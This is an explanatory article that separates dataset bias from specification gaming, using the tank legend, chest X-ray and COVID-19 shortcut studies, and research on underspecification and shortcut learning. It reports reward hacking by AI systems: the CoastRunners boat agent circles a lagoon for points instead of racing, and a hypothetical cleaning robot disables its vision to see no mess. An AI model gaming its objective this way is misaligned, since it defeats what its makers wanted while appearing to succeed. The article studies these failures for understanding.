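# Dataset bias or misbehaviour: telling a skewed training set from a system that games its objective

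## What a learning system is given, and what its makers want

In machine learning, a computer adjusts a program using examples or scores, so nobody has to write the program's rules by hand. The resulting program can do well on every measurement its makers took and still fail at its job. One cause is dataset bias, in which the program comes to depend on a pattern in the examples that does not hold in the world. Another is specification gaming, in which the program gets a high score in a way its makers did not want. Researchers also call this reward hacking when the score is a reward. The two failures can look alike from the outside, but they need different fixes.

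People often explain dataset bias and misbehaviour with two stories. In the first, which is probably a legend, the US Army wants a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. The network sorts the researchers' photographs perfectly but fails on the Army's own, because the researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network learned to recognise the weather. The second story happened in 2016, when OpenAI, an AI company, trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle in a lagoon collecting points without ever finishing the race.

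### The tank legend

Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* is the fullest attempt to trace the tank story. It includes a 2008 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, who warned that the story might not be true. In his version, researchers have 200 photographs, 100 with camouflaged tanks and 100 without. They train a neural network on half of them, and it classifies the other half without a mistake. The Pentagon then tries its own photographs and finds that the network does no better than chance.

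Almost every detail changes from one telling to the next. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. The photographs differ in cloud, shadow or time of day, or because one roll of film was developed darker than the other. In some versions somebody notices the problem within hours, and in others the network fails in front of an audience of officers. Yudkowsky puts the tanks under cloud, while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, puts them in the sun. One man remembers hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network. None of the versions can be traced to a report of an actual experiment.

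In a 1992 article, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus tell almost the whole tale and call it a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he retold the tale in a book the same year. Jeff Kaufman's separate search, described in *Detecting Tanks*, also led him to the 1992 article. The article's date ruled out a widely reused set of images that had looked like a possible origin.

The most likely origin of the tank story is a comment from the audience at a conference. Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, described it in a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, which appeared in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, a discussion on the website LessWrong. Fredkin wrote that about half a century earlier he had heard a speaker in Los Angeles explain how to train a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin told the speaker that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one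 without on a cloudy day, so the net might only have learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not claim that anyone ever checked whether it had.

Branwen thinks the talk was about the work of Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who built a system in the early 1960s to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later said it worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. In Branwen's reconstruction, nobody could then publish an answer to Fredkin, listeners repeated his suggestion until it was taken for a finding, and later tellers added the scene in which the Army discovers the mistake.

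The link between Fredkin's talk and Kanal's project is a conjecture, since Fredkin's email does not name the speaker. If the conjecture is right, the system may well not have had the flaw, because a 1962 report by Kanal and others describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images. Dataset bias does occur in practice, and the legend is a simple illustration of it, but it is not evidence of how often it happens.

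### The boat race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei give a first-hand account of the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people who play the game, CoastRunners, think the aim is to finish the course quickly, and preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

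The agent (a program that acts in an environment) found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It also caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

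*Specification gaming*, a later post from the AI laboratory DeepMind (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. According to OpenAI, the points were the game's own score. OpenAI's first-hand account is the better guide, and it makes the mistake easier to sympathise with, because OpenAI used an existing score that it assumed measured racing, rather than designing a reward for hitting targets.

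### How such systems learn

The tank network is a case of supervised learning. Each photograph comes with a label, "tank" or "no tank", that a person has attached to it, and training changes the network's internal numbers little by little so as to lower a loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels. Write xᵢ for a photograph, yᵢ for its label, f for the network and ℓ for the penalty on a single answer. With n photographs, training then tries to make this average small:

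L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Tanks enter the formula only through the labels. Any rule that reproduces the labels gets the same low loss, and "answer tank when the sky is overcast" reproduces all of them.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a number called the reward instead of from labelled answers. The agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent receives a reward. Training makes the actions that brought more reward more likely. For the boat, the reward came from the game's points.

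Evolutionary search works more like animal breeding. The computer copies candidate programs, makes random changes to the copies, and breeds from those that do best on a fitness function, a score that the researcher chooses (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, 2018). The paper's example is a walking robot whose fitness is the distance it covers before it falls. If boat-racing programs were bred this way, with the game's points as fitness, a program that circled in the lagoon would leave more offspring than one that finished the race.

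Loss, reward and fitness are all objectives, meaning quantities that training lowers or raises. The intended task is what the makers want the system to do, whether or not they wrote it down. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines an accident as a case where the designer had a task in mind, "perhaps informally specified", and the system built for that task produced harmful and unexpected results. Because training needs something it can measure, makers often settle for a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended task, such as points for finishing a race. OpenAI remarked after the boat race that using a proxy often works well, and that writing down exactly what one wants is often difficult or infeasible.

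Makers usually test a system on held-out data, examples they set aside before training, to check that it hasn't just memorised the training examples. A network that had learned a hundred separate facts about a hundred photographs would fail on new ones. In Yudkowsky's version, the tank network passes this test, but so would a rule based only on whether the sky is overcast, because the weather matches the presence of tanks in both halves of the 200 photographs. That rule would get 100 out of 100 on both the training and held-out sets. If half of the Army's photographs contain tanks and the weather is unrelated to which ones do, the same rule would be right about half the time, no better than chance.

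Branwen notes that in some versions of the story, the network already fails on the held-out photographs. That would be overfitting, where a system learns accidental details of its particular examples. Collecting more photographs in the same two kinds of weather might fix overfitting, but it wouldn't help a network that had learned to recognise the weather.

The move from the researchers' photographs to the Army's is a distribution shift, a change between the situations a system encounters in training and those it encounters in use. Such shifts also occur in tasks without labelled pictures. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several for an agent that has to reach a target on a grid. The agent may start from a different side, or obstacles that stood still may start to move one cell at each step. The agent's view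 of its surroundings may be shifted by a cell, and the rewards may change.

The boat circled in the same game it had trained on, under the same scoring, so its failure did not depend on any shift from training. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has separate entries for the two kinds of failure. "Out-of-distribution failure" is when a system fails on inputs, environments or tasks it did not encounter in training, as the tank network did. "Goal misspecification" is when the objective is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wanted, as the boat's points were.

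### What "bias" means

The word "bias" is confusing here because people in the field use it for several unrelated things. In "dataset bias" it means a skewed sample. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey of the subject, uses the narrower term "selection bias" for skew caused by how the training inputs were selected. A photographer who visits the tanks only on cloudy days introduces this kind of bias.

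An inductive bias is a learner's built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well. It is not a defect, because without it a learner would have no grounds for choosing between those rules. The tank photographs, for example, fit both a rule about tanks and a rule about clouds. Branwen gives the example of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, which favour edges and small shapes over the picture's average brightness. He thinks they are much less likely than the simple networks of the 1960s to learn a rule about the weather.

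Outside the field, bias mostly means unfair treatment of a group of people. Alexander Harrowell's 2017 retelling of the tank story, one of several that Branwen collected, puts it next to the case of a London medical school whose program had learned that its successful students were usually white. Branwen objects that these are different problems. If a pattern holds in the world as well as in the sample, a program that picks it up is predicting correctly, whether or not the prediction should be used. This distinction holds even if he is wrong about which students succeed, which is open to dispute. A school could make unfair decisions from a representative sample, and the tank photographs are skewed without involving any group of people.

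(Engineers also call one type of adjustable number inside a network a "bias". As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, that is a mathematical term with no connection to distorted judgement.)

### The right thing poorly, the wrong thing well

Branwen wants people to stop telling the tank story partly because he thinks it draws attention to the smaller danger. He writes that he worries more about algorithms that learn to "do well the wrong thing for the right reasons" from perfect data than about those that learn to "do poorly the right thing for the wrong reasons" from carelessly collected data. The boat is an example of the first kind, since it was better than people at collecting points, which was the wrong job, while the tank network did the right job badly.

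His main argument is that representative data cannot fix a wrong reward function, and that a better learning algorithm makes things worse because it pursues the wrong objective more effectively. He adds that people think about where their data come from but tend not to think about the consequences of a wrong classification, and that dataset bias tends to correct itself in a system that keeps learning. He gives examples of both failures but does not measure how common either is, so his ranking of the dangers is a judgement, and one can reject it while still accepting the contrast he draws.

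Amodei and colleagues sort failures in a similar way, by where in the process things went wrong. If the designer wrote down the wrong objective, harm can follow "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". If the objective was right, the system may still decide badly because its training data were "insufficient or poorly curated", or because the model could not represent what it needed to. They also describe a case that Branwen's contrast leaves out, in which the designer can recognise a good outcome but cannot practically check often, so the system has to extrapolate from a few checks.

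Their running example, an imaginary robot that cleans offices, can go wrong in any of these ways. If its reward depends on finding no mess, it might disable its own vision. If it has trained only in offices, its methods might be dangerous on a factory floor. And if it can only occasionally ask people whether a stray object is theirs, it must guess about the rest.

The contrast between a skewed training set and a gamed objective is harder to apply to the tank and the boat than it looks, because each case can also be described as the other kind of failure. Both systems took a shortcut, a decision rule that works in training but does not carry out the intended task in general. The tank network got a perfect score on its objective in a way nobody wanted, which is close to a description of gaming. The boat's shortcut existed only because of where the targets happened to lie in one game. On another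 course the points might have tracked racing quite well, so perhaps OpenAI had an unlucky sample of racecourses. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of specifying the task, so in their usage a badly chosen course is a badly specified task.

An anecdote from the same LessWrong discussion is even harder to classify. A dog owner sat on the floor and taught a dog to roll over, using food as the reward. At the third session the owner sat in a chair and gave the usual signal. The dog shuffled quickly to the right, hit the wall and fell over. The owner explained that the dog had actually learned to point its head at the owner and keep shuffling right until it had flipped all the way round. Branwen lists this as a case of a wrongly specified reward. But the food had presumably followed genuine rolls when the owner sat on the floor, and the trick failed when the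 owner moved to a chair, which suggests instead that the early sessions were too similar.

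## Dataset bias, or patterns that hold in the sample and not in the world

A skewed sample does harm when some feature predicts the right answer in training and then predicts it differently, or not at all, in use. Write Y for the label, S for the feature, and P(Y|S) for the probability of the label given the feature. In the tank legend, Y is whether a photograph contains a tank and S is whether the sky is overcast. The training data are biased with respect to S if S carries information about Y in the sample and

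P(Y|S) in training ≠ P(Y|S) in use.

Dataset bias describes the data and the place of use, but does not specify what the system does. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, also separates the data from the model's behaviour. A "spurious correlation" is a link in the data between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task, and a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on such a link.

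### Two hospitals

Suppose a developer has 500 chest X-rays from hospital A and 500 from hospital B. Hospital A takes the serious cases, and 450 of its patients are ill, compared with 50 at B. The two hospitals' images look slightly different, so a network can tell where each one came from. If it labels every image from A as ill and every image from B as healthy, it is right about 450 patients at each hospital, or 90% of the total. A rule based on the lungs is right 85% of the time.

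If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, the average loss is 0.10 for the hospital rule and 0.15 for the lung rule. By the training score, then, the hospital rule is the correct choice. Combining the two rules doesn't change this. Say the lung rule is right about 85% of ill patients and 85% of healthy ones at both hospitals. Among the patients at A whose lungs look clear, there will be on average 42.5 healthy people and 67.5 ill ones, so "ill" is still the better guess. The reverse holds at B. The most accurate yes-or-no rule for this sample ignores the lungs altogether. (A network that outputs probabilities would still gain something from the lungs, because they would make it more confident about some patients than about others.)

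Now suppose half the patients at each hospital are ill, so P(ill|A) falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The hospital rule is right about 250 ill patients at A and 250 healthy ones at B, so its accuracy is 50%. The lung rule's accuracy stays at 85%.

Many other changes would not have lowered the score. If A sent 900 of the next 1,000 X-rays and B sent 100, with the same rates of illness as before, the hospital rule would get 810 + 90 = 900 right. The mix of hospitals is very different, but the score is the same because P(ill|A) and P(ill|B) have not changed.

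The definition needs one refinement, because a genuine sign of illness can also meet it. If the lung rule is used to screen a population in which 10 people in 1,000 are ill, it flags 8.5 of the 10 ill people and 148.5 of the 990 healthy ones. A flagged person then has about a 5% chance of being ill, compared with 85% in the training sample. P(Y|S) has changed, even though the rule detects suspicious lungs as well as before. A better test is P(S|Y), the share of ill patients who show the feature. For suspicious lungs it is 85% in both places, but for coming from hospital A it was 90% in training and 50% afterwards. Screeners can correct for an illness becoming rarer, but no such correction makes a rule about hospitals useful once the hospitals no longer differ.

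### Collections of photographs

Computer-vision researchers build large collections of labelled photographs that are supposed to represent the visual world. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested whether they do in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections and trained a classifier to name the collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. The collections differed in how they showed the same kind of object, as well as in their mix of city and countryside scenes. When pictures were cropped to show only a car, a classifier could still pick the right collection out of five 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. One collection tended towards side views and another towards racing cars.

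Being able to tell which collection a picture came from does no harm by itself, so they also tested object recognition. For each of six collections, they trained a classifier to find pictures containing cars, then tested it on all six. They scored the results by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when pictures with cars rank above those without. Classifiers averaged 53.4 on the collection they were trained on and 27.5 on the others. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 to 26.7, while the one trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2 to 32.6.

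Those drops reflect difficulty as well as bias, since some collections are easier than others. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 76.7 on Caltech-101. ImageNet can hardly represent Caltech-101 better than it represents itself, so Caltech-101 is probably easier. Comparing classifiers on the same test set is fairer. On ImageNet's car pictures, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4, while those trained on the other five collections averaged 29.4, which is still a large drop.

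Torralba and Efros suggest several causes of the skew. People choose certain kinds of image and photograph objects in habitual ways. For example, nearly all the mugs in a Google image search had the handle on the right. Different people also give the same thing different labels. They thought the cause researchers most neglected was the choice of counterexamples. Boats nearly always appear on water, so a classifier can find boats by finding water unless the collection also contains many images of rivers and lakes without boats.

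They also consider whether the learning algorithms are at fault. People grow up in narrow surroundings and still learn to see, so perhaps a better algorithm could cope with a narrow collection. They partly agree, but point out that if every car in a collection is a racing car seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will classify a family saloon seen from the side as a car. No one can measure a collection's bias directly either, because that would require an unbiased sample of the visual world for comparison. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) adds that any finite set of images covers only some aspects of that world. Some skew is therefore unavoidable, but it matters only if it is related to the label.

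### Chest X-rays

The two invented hospitals have close counterparts in real medical data. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana.

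They scored their networks by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. But it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Much of the 0.931 must have come from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, gives 0.861.

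To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every sample, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
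| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became more predictive of the diagnosis, the network did better on data from the hospitals it was trained on and worse on data from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the rise in the middle column doesn't depend on them. This experiment is the best evidence here that the skew causes the failure, because the researchers changed the skew and kept the rest of the design fixed.

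A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Technicians place a small metal token in the image to mark left and right, and the tokens differ between hospitals. But removing the tokens would not have hidden the hospital, because most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it.

The hospitals may also have differed in what they counted as pneumonia. Mount Sinai's labels came from a program that processed the radiologists' reports and counted a case as positive even if the report only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore come from the labelling rather than the patients, though a network can exploit the gap in either case.

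Researchers who rushed to detect COVID-19 in 2020 often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then matched the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive X-rays, gathered largely from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

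DeGrave and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The drop also appeared when they counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image, which makes it unlikely that the Spanish cases were just harder to see. Finally, they edited the images, in one case swapping the left-right markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the network's odds that the negative patient had COVID-19 by a factor of about a million, a far larger increase than almost any of 1,000 swaps of random same-sized patches produced.

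Drawing both classes from the same region did not fix the problem. When the researchers trained on the Valencia images instead, performance again fell on the other dataset. The positive Valencia images came from several hospitals and the negative ones from a single hospital in an earlier period, so a network could still tell the sources apart.

More careful collection can remove particular cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to respond to one suspected cue at a time. Using either sharpness or contrast, these networks could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain other cues.

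The misleading feature can also be a trait of the patients, such as age. In *Exploiting and Preventing Shortcuts*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained networks to diagnose heart failure from X-rays skewed towards people aged 63 and over. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.66 and a method meant to discourage shortcuts gave 0.84, though their uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. If the gain is real, the images contained useful signs of the disease that the ordinarily trained networks did not use.

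### Insects and robots

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has described making the tank mistake himself. His project needed photographs of many kinds of insect, which were kept in vials of alcohol and sorted into boxes by kind. The students he hired photographed one box at a time, so they photographed one kind at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the regions of an image that most influence the answer, showed that it was relying on the bubbles. Dietterich advised randomising the order of the work even when you don't know what you are guarding against. This is a first-hand anecdote, not a controlled experiment, but unlike the tank story it has a known source.

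More data may not remove such accidents. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines programs that control robot arms after training on recorded demonstrations. The programs receive camera images and a written instruction and learn to reproduce the demonstrator's movements, which serve as labels. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, has over a million recordings. Yet when the researchers asked three programs trained on it to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a Coke can. The spoon and can tasks appear in different parts of the collection, and the programs had apparently matched the look of the scene to the wrong part.

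Xing and colleagues blame two properties of the collection. Each part has little variety, because one laboratory usually films a few tasks from a few angles. And the parts hardly overlap, which they call fragmentation. They measure the resulting link between a relevant factor u, such as the task, and an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera angle, by normalised mutual information. It is 0 when knowing one factor tells you nothing about the other and 1 when it tells you everything. For two equally large parts that share no tasks and no angles, with u and v independent inside each part, it equals

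4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and angles inside the two parts, measured in bits. If each part has one task and one angle, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the angle gives the task away completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, C is 8 and the result is one third.

Variety helps less than the formula suggests. In both examples, the camera angle still reveals exactly which part a recording came from, which is always one bit of information. The fraction shrinks because there is more left to learn about the task once you know the part. Only overlap removes the link itself. A second result in the paper reflects this, since its upper limit reaches zero when the two parts share all their tasks and angles.

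The experiments fit this reading. The researchers took π0, a program already trained on large robot datasets, and trained it further on two objects, each filmed from its own camera angle. When they switched the angles, a real robot arm succeeded 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both angles, success on the switched pairings rose to 75%. In a simulation, raising the number of camera angles from two to ten while giving each task its own angle cut another program's success to zero. The added variety made results worse because it tied each task to its own cue. The real-world test was small, and the study does not identify which cues programs rely on in the full collection. It therefore supports the proposed mechanism better than it explains any particular failure.

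### Overfitting, leakage and true correlations

Overfitting cannot explain the pneumonia results, because Zech and colleagues tested every network on patients it had not trained on and stopped training when performance on a separate set of images stopped improving. More data, the usual remedy for overfitting, does not necessarily help against shortcuts in medical imaging, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*.

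Label leakage means that the input contains information that exists only because somebody already knew the answer. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and many of the NIH images labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A network could score well on these images by detecting tubes, but in an emergency department it might then miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has no tube yet. Leakage often produces dataset bias, as it does here, because the absence of a tube is much weaker evidence against a collapsed lung before treatment than after it. Leakage is distinguished by its timing, since the cue appears only after the diagnosis that the system is supposed to make.

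Some correlations exist in the world but are still unwanted in a trained system. Waterbirds appear over water more often than land birds do, and a fair sample of bird photographs would show it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such a link world-induced and contrasts it with a sampling-induced one, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. The survey counts both as spurious if the makers want the system to judge the bird by its body. By the definition used here, only the signature is dataset bias, as long as the system is used on birds in their usual places. In a medical example from Zech and colleagues, hospitals use portable scanners for patients too unwell to travel to the radiology department. A network that raises its estimate of disease for portable images might therefore do well everywhere and still tell doctors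 little they don't already know.

### Rulers beside skin lesions

Dermatologists often place a ruler beside a mole that worries them, or mark the skin around it with ink, before photographing it. Researchers have reported classifiers that treat these rulers and ink marks as signs of cancer. Because the marks reflect a doctor's suspicion, they are informative, which makes this a less clear case of dataset bias than people often suggest.

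Whether a training set counts as biased depends on where the classifier trained on it is used. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs of skin lesions. Of the 200 that include a ruler, 100 show cancer, and of the 800 that don't, 40 do. The chance of cancer is therefore 50% with a ruler and 5% without. If the doctors keep measuring the lesions that worry them, both figures stay the same in use, and the data are not biased with respect to rulers. If the clinic then decides to put a ruler in every photograph, the chance of cancer given a ruler falls to 140 in 1,000, or 14%, and a classifier that relied on rulers raises more false alarms. If patients instead photograph their own moles at home without a ruler, the same classifier, trained on the same photographs, may miss cancers.

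It is fair to object that relying on the ruler was a fault from the start, since the makers wanted a judgement of the skin. A doctor who measures a mole and then consults the classifier gets her own suspicion back as if it were a second opinion. This objection would hold even if the correlation never weakened, so it concerns what the classifier adds, not whether the sample matched the world. One can test this by scoring the classifier separately on lesions with rulers and lesions without. If it can't rank the lesions within either group, it adds nothing to what the doctor already thought. It seems best to call the ruler a shortcut whether or not the correlation changes, and to use "dataset bias" only when it does.

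### Why a held-out set misses the fault

A held-out set drawn from the same source as the training set has the same P(Y|S), as in the tank legend. On 1,000 held-out X-rays from the invented hospitals A and B, the hospital rule again scores about 90% and the lung rule about 85%, so picking the higher score means picking the wrong rule. A larger held-out set doesn't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of performance at those hospitals under those conditions. The hospital rule's measured score will typically land within a percentage point or so of 90% with 1,000 images, and within about a tenth of a point with 100,000.

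Sometimes the held-out data contains evidence of the bias, but the average score hides it. Of the 1,000 held-out patients, about 50 are healthy people at A and 50 are ill people at B, and the hospital rule gets all 100 wrong. Scoring the hospitals separately would show that the rule finds no ill patients at B. But this kind of check is possible only if the relevant feature was recorded and someone has a reason to look at it. Zech and colleagues found that a network could separate Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients without error, and learned only afterwards that the two departments used different makes of scanner, one of which stored its images with the colours inverted. The data must also contain exceptions to the pattern. There are none in the tank legend, and there were none in the COVID-19 dataset that took its ill and healthy patients from separate sources.

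Testing a network at a new hospital removes the dependence on the original data source, but the result can mislead in both directions. The score may fall because the new cases are harder, or hold up because the new hospital's data contain the same misleading cue. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network that uses sex to predict the disease can pass the test. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. They measured the half that disappeared on new data, but they inferred how much of the rest came from shared cues.

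## Why a learner takes one pattern in the data and not another

In the two-hospital example, any learner that lowers its training loss would have moved towards the hospital rule, so it is fair to blame the data. In the tank legend, the clouds fit the labels no better than the tanks did. If a network learned to detect the clouds anyway, something about the network or its training must have led it there.

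### Opportunity and preference

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a shortcut requires both an opportunity in the data and a learner that takes it. An opportunity is an unintended way to get the labels right. Whether the learner takes it depends on how it combines the features of its input (the properties a decision can depend on). For example, grass offers an opportunity because most photographs of grazing animals show it. A rule that also required an animal's shape would do little harm, but one network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of sheep.

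The simplest demonstration in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them by at least three rules, using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when location no longer indicated the answer, because it had learned to classify by location.

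The network's design helps to explain why. It was fully connected, so every pixel had its own adjustable weight. Such a network can work out the location without using shape, by adding up the brightness in two corners and subtracting the brightness in the other two. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, which makes location much harder to use. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, though it might have counted white pixels instead. The same pictures can therefore lead to different rules in different networks, so calling the data biased identifies only part of the cause.

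The learner contributes its inductive bias, which has several sources besides the network's design, including the loss and the optimiser. The usual classification loss does little to make a network keep learning once a simple rule separates the classes. The optimiser, which adjusts the weights step by step, also matters. Common optimisers tend towards simple rules, and large steps favour patterns that many examples share, while small steps make it easier to memorise complicated ones. Geirhos and colleagues also count the training data as part of the inductive bias, but separating the learner's contribution from the data's requires leaving it out.

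### Fifty networks from one recipe

Even a fixed design, loss and dataset may not determine which rule a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different systems that do about equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from a structural failure, where the intended rule scores worse than the shortcut, as at the two hospitals. When training is underspecified, the intended rule may be among the best-scoring ones, but the score does not favour it over the others.

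To test for this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the ImageNet collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, and trained 30 copies of it further on ImageNet, varying only the random choices in that further training. Then they ran stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary held-out set does not cover. Some used corrupted versions of the ImageNet pictures, and another used ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

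| Test pictures | ResNet-50, average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT, average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied about twenty times as much. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures also poorly predicted its accuracy on the corrupted ones. The researchers also found that ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

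These results show that the data alone do not determine what a network learns, but they do not show that chance explains most failures. The average ResNet-50 lost 56 percentage points on pixelated pictures, while the standard deviation between copies was only 2.4 points, so most of the loss must come from something the copies had in common. D'Amour and colleagues point out that changing the seed produces only some of the rules that training could return, so the true range may be wider.

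### Measuring the learner's share

Geirhos and colleagues write that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". This claim is nearly circular unless we can say what makes a solution easy without looking at what the network learned. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tried to do that by separately varying a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

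They generated artificial examples, each with a label y of −1 or +1 and two hidden numbers. The core feature z_c has the same sign as the label 90% of the time. The shortcut feature z_s is usually less reliable. The network never receives these two numbers directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are fixed random directions and the two α values set how strongly each feature shows up in the list. Raising α_s is like turning up the volume on the shortcut: it becomes louder but no more accurate.

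Some use of the shortcut is sensible, because two imperfect features together predict better than one. A learner should therefore be compared with an ideal classifier, which makes the best possible use of both features regardless of their volume. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the ideal classifier in this set-up still uses it, but gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight.

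To compare the two, the researchers tried 900 combinations of z_s and z_c, spread evenly over a grid. Let a_s be the share of combinations on which a classifier's answer matches the sign of the shortcut, and a_c the share on which it matches the sign of the core feature. Their measure then amounts to

reliance = |2a_s − 1| − |2a_c − 1|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the ideal classifier

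Reliance is +1 if the answers follow only the shortcut and −1 if they follow only the core feature. Suppose the two features are equally predictive, so that the ideal classifier's reliance is 0. Suppose also that the features agree on half of the grid, where the network's answers match both, and conflict on the other half, where its answers follow the shortcut 80% of the time. Its answers then match the shortcut on 90% of the whole grid (a_s = 0.9) and the core feature on 60% (a_c = 0.6), so its reliance is (2a_s − 1) − (2a_c − 1) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. All of this reliance is shortcut bias, because the ideal classifier's reliance is 0.

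When the two features were equally predictive, the trained networks relied more on the more prominent one. When the shortcut was prominent enough, they relied on it more than on the other feature, even though it was less predictive. One example network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased. Linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, had little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear step was enough to produce the bias.

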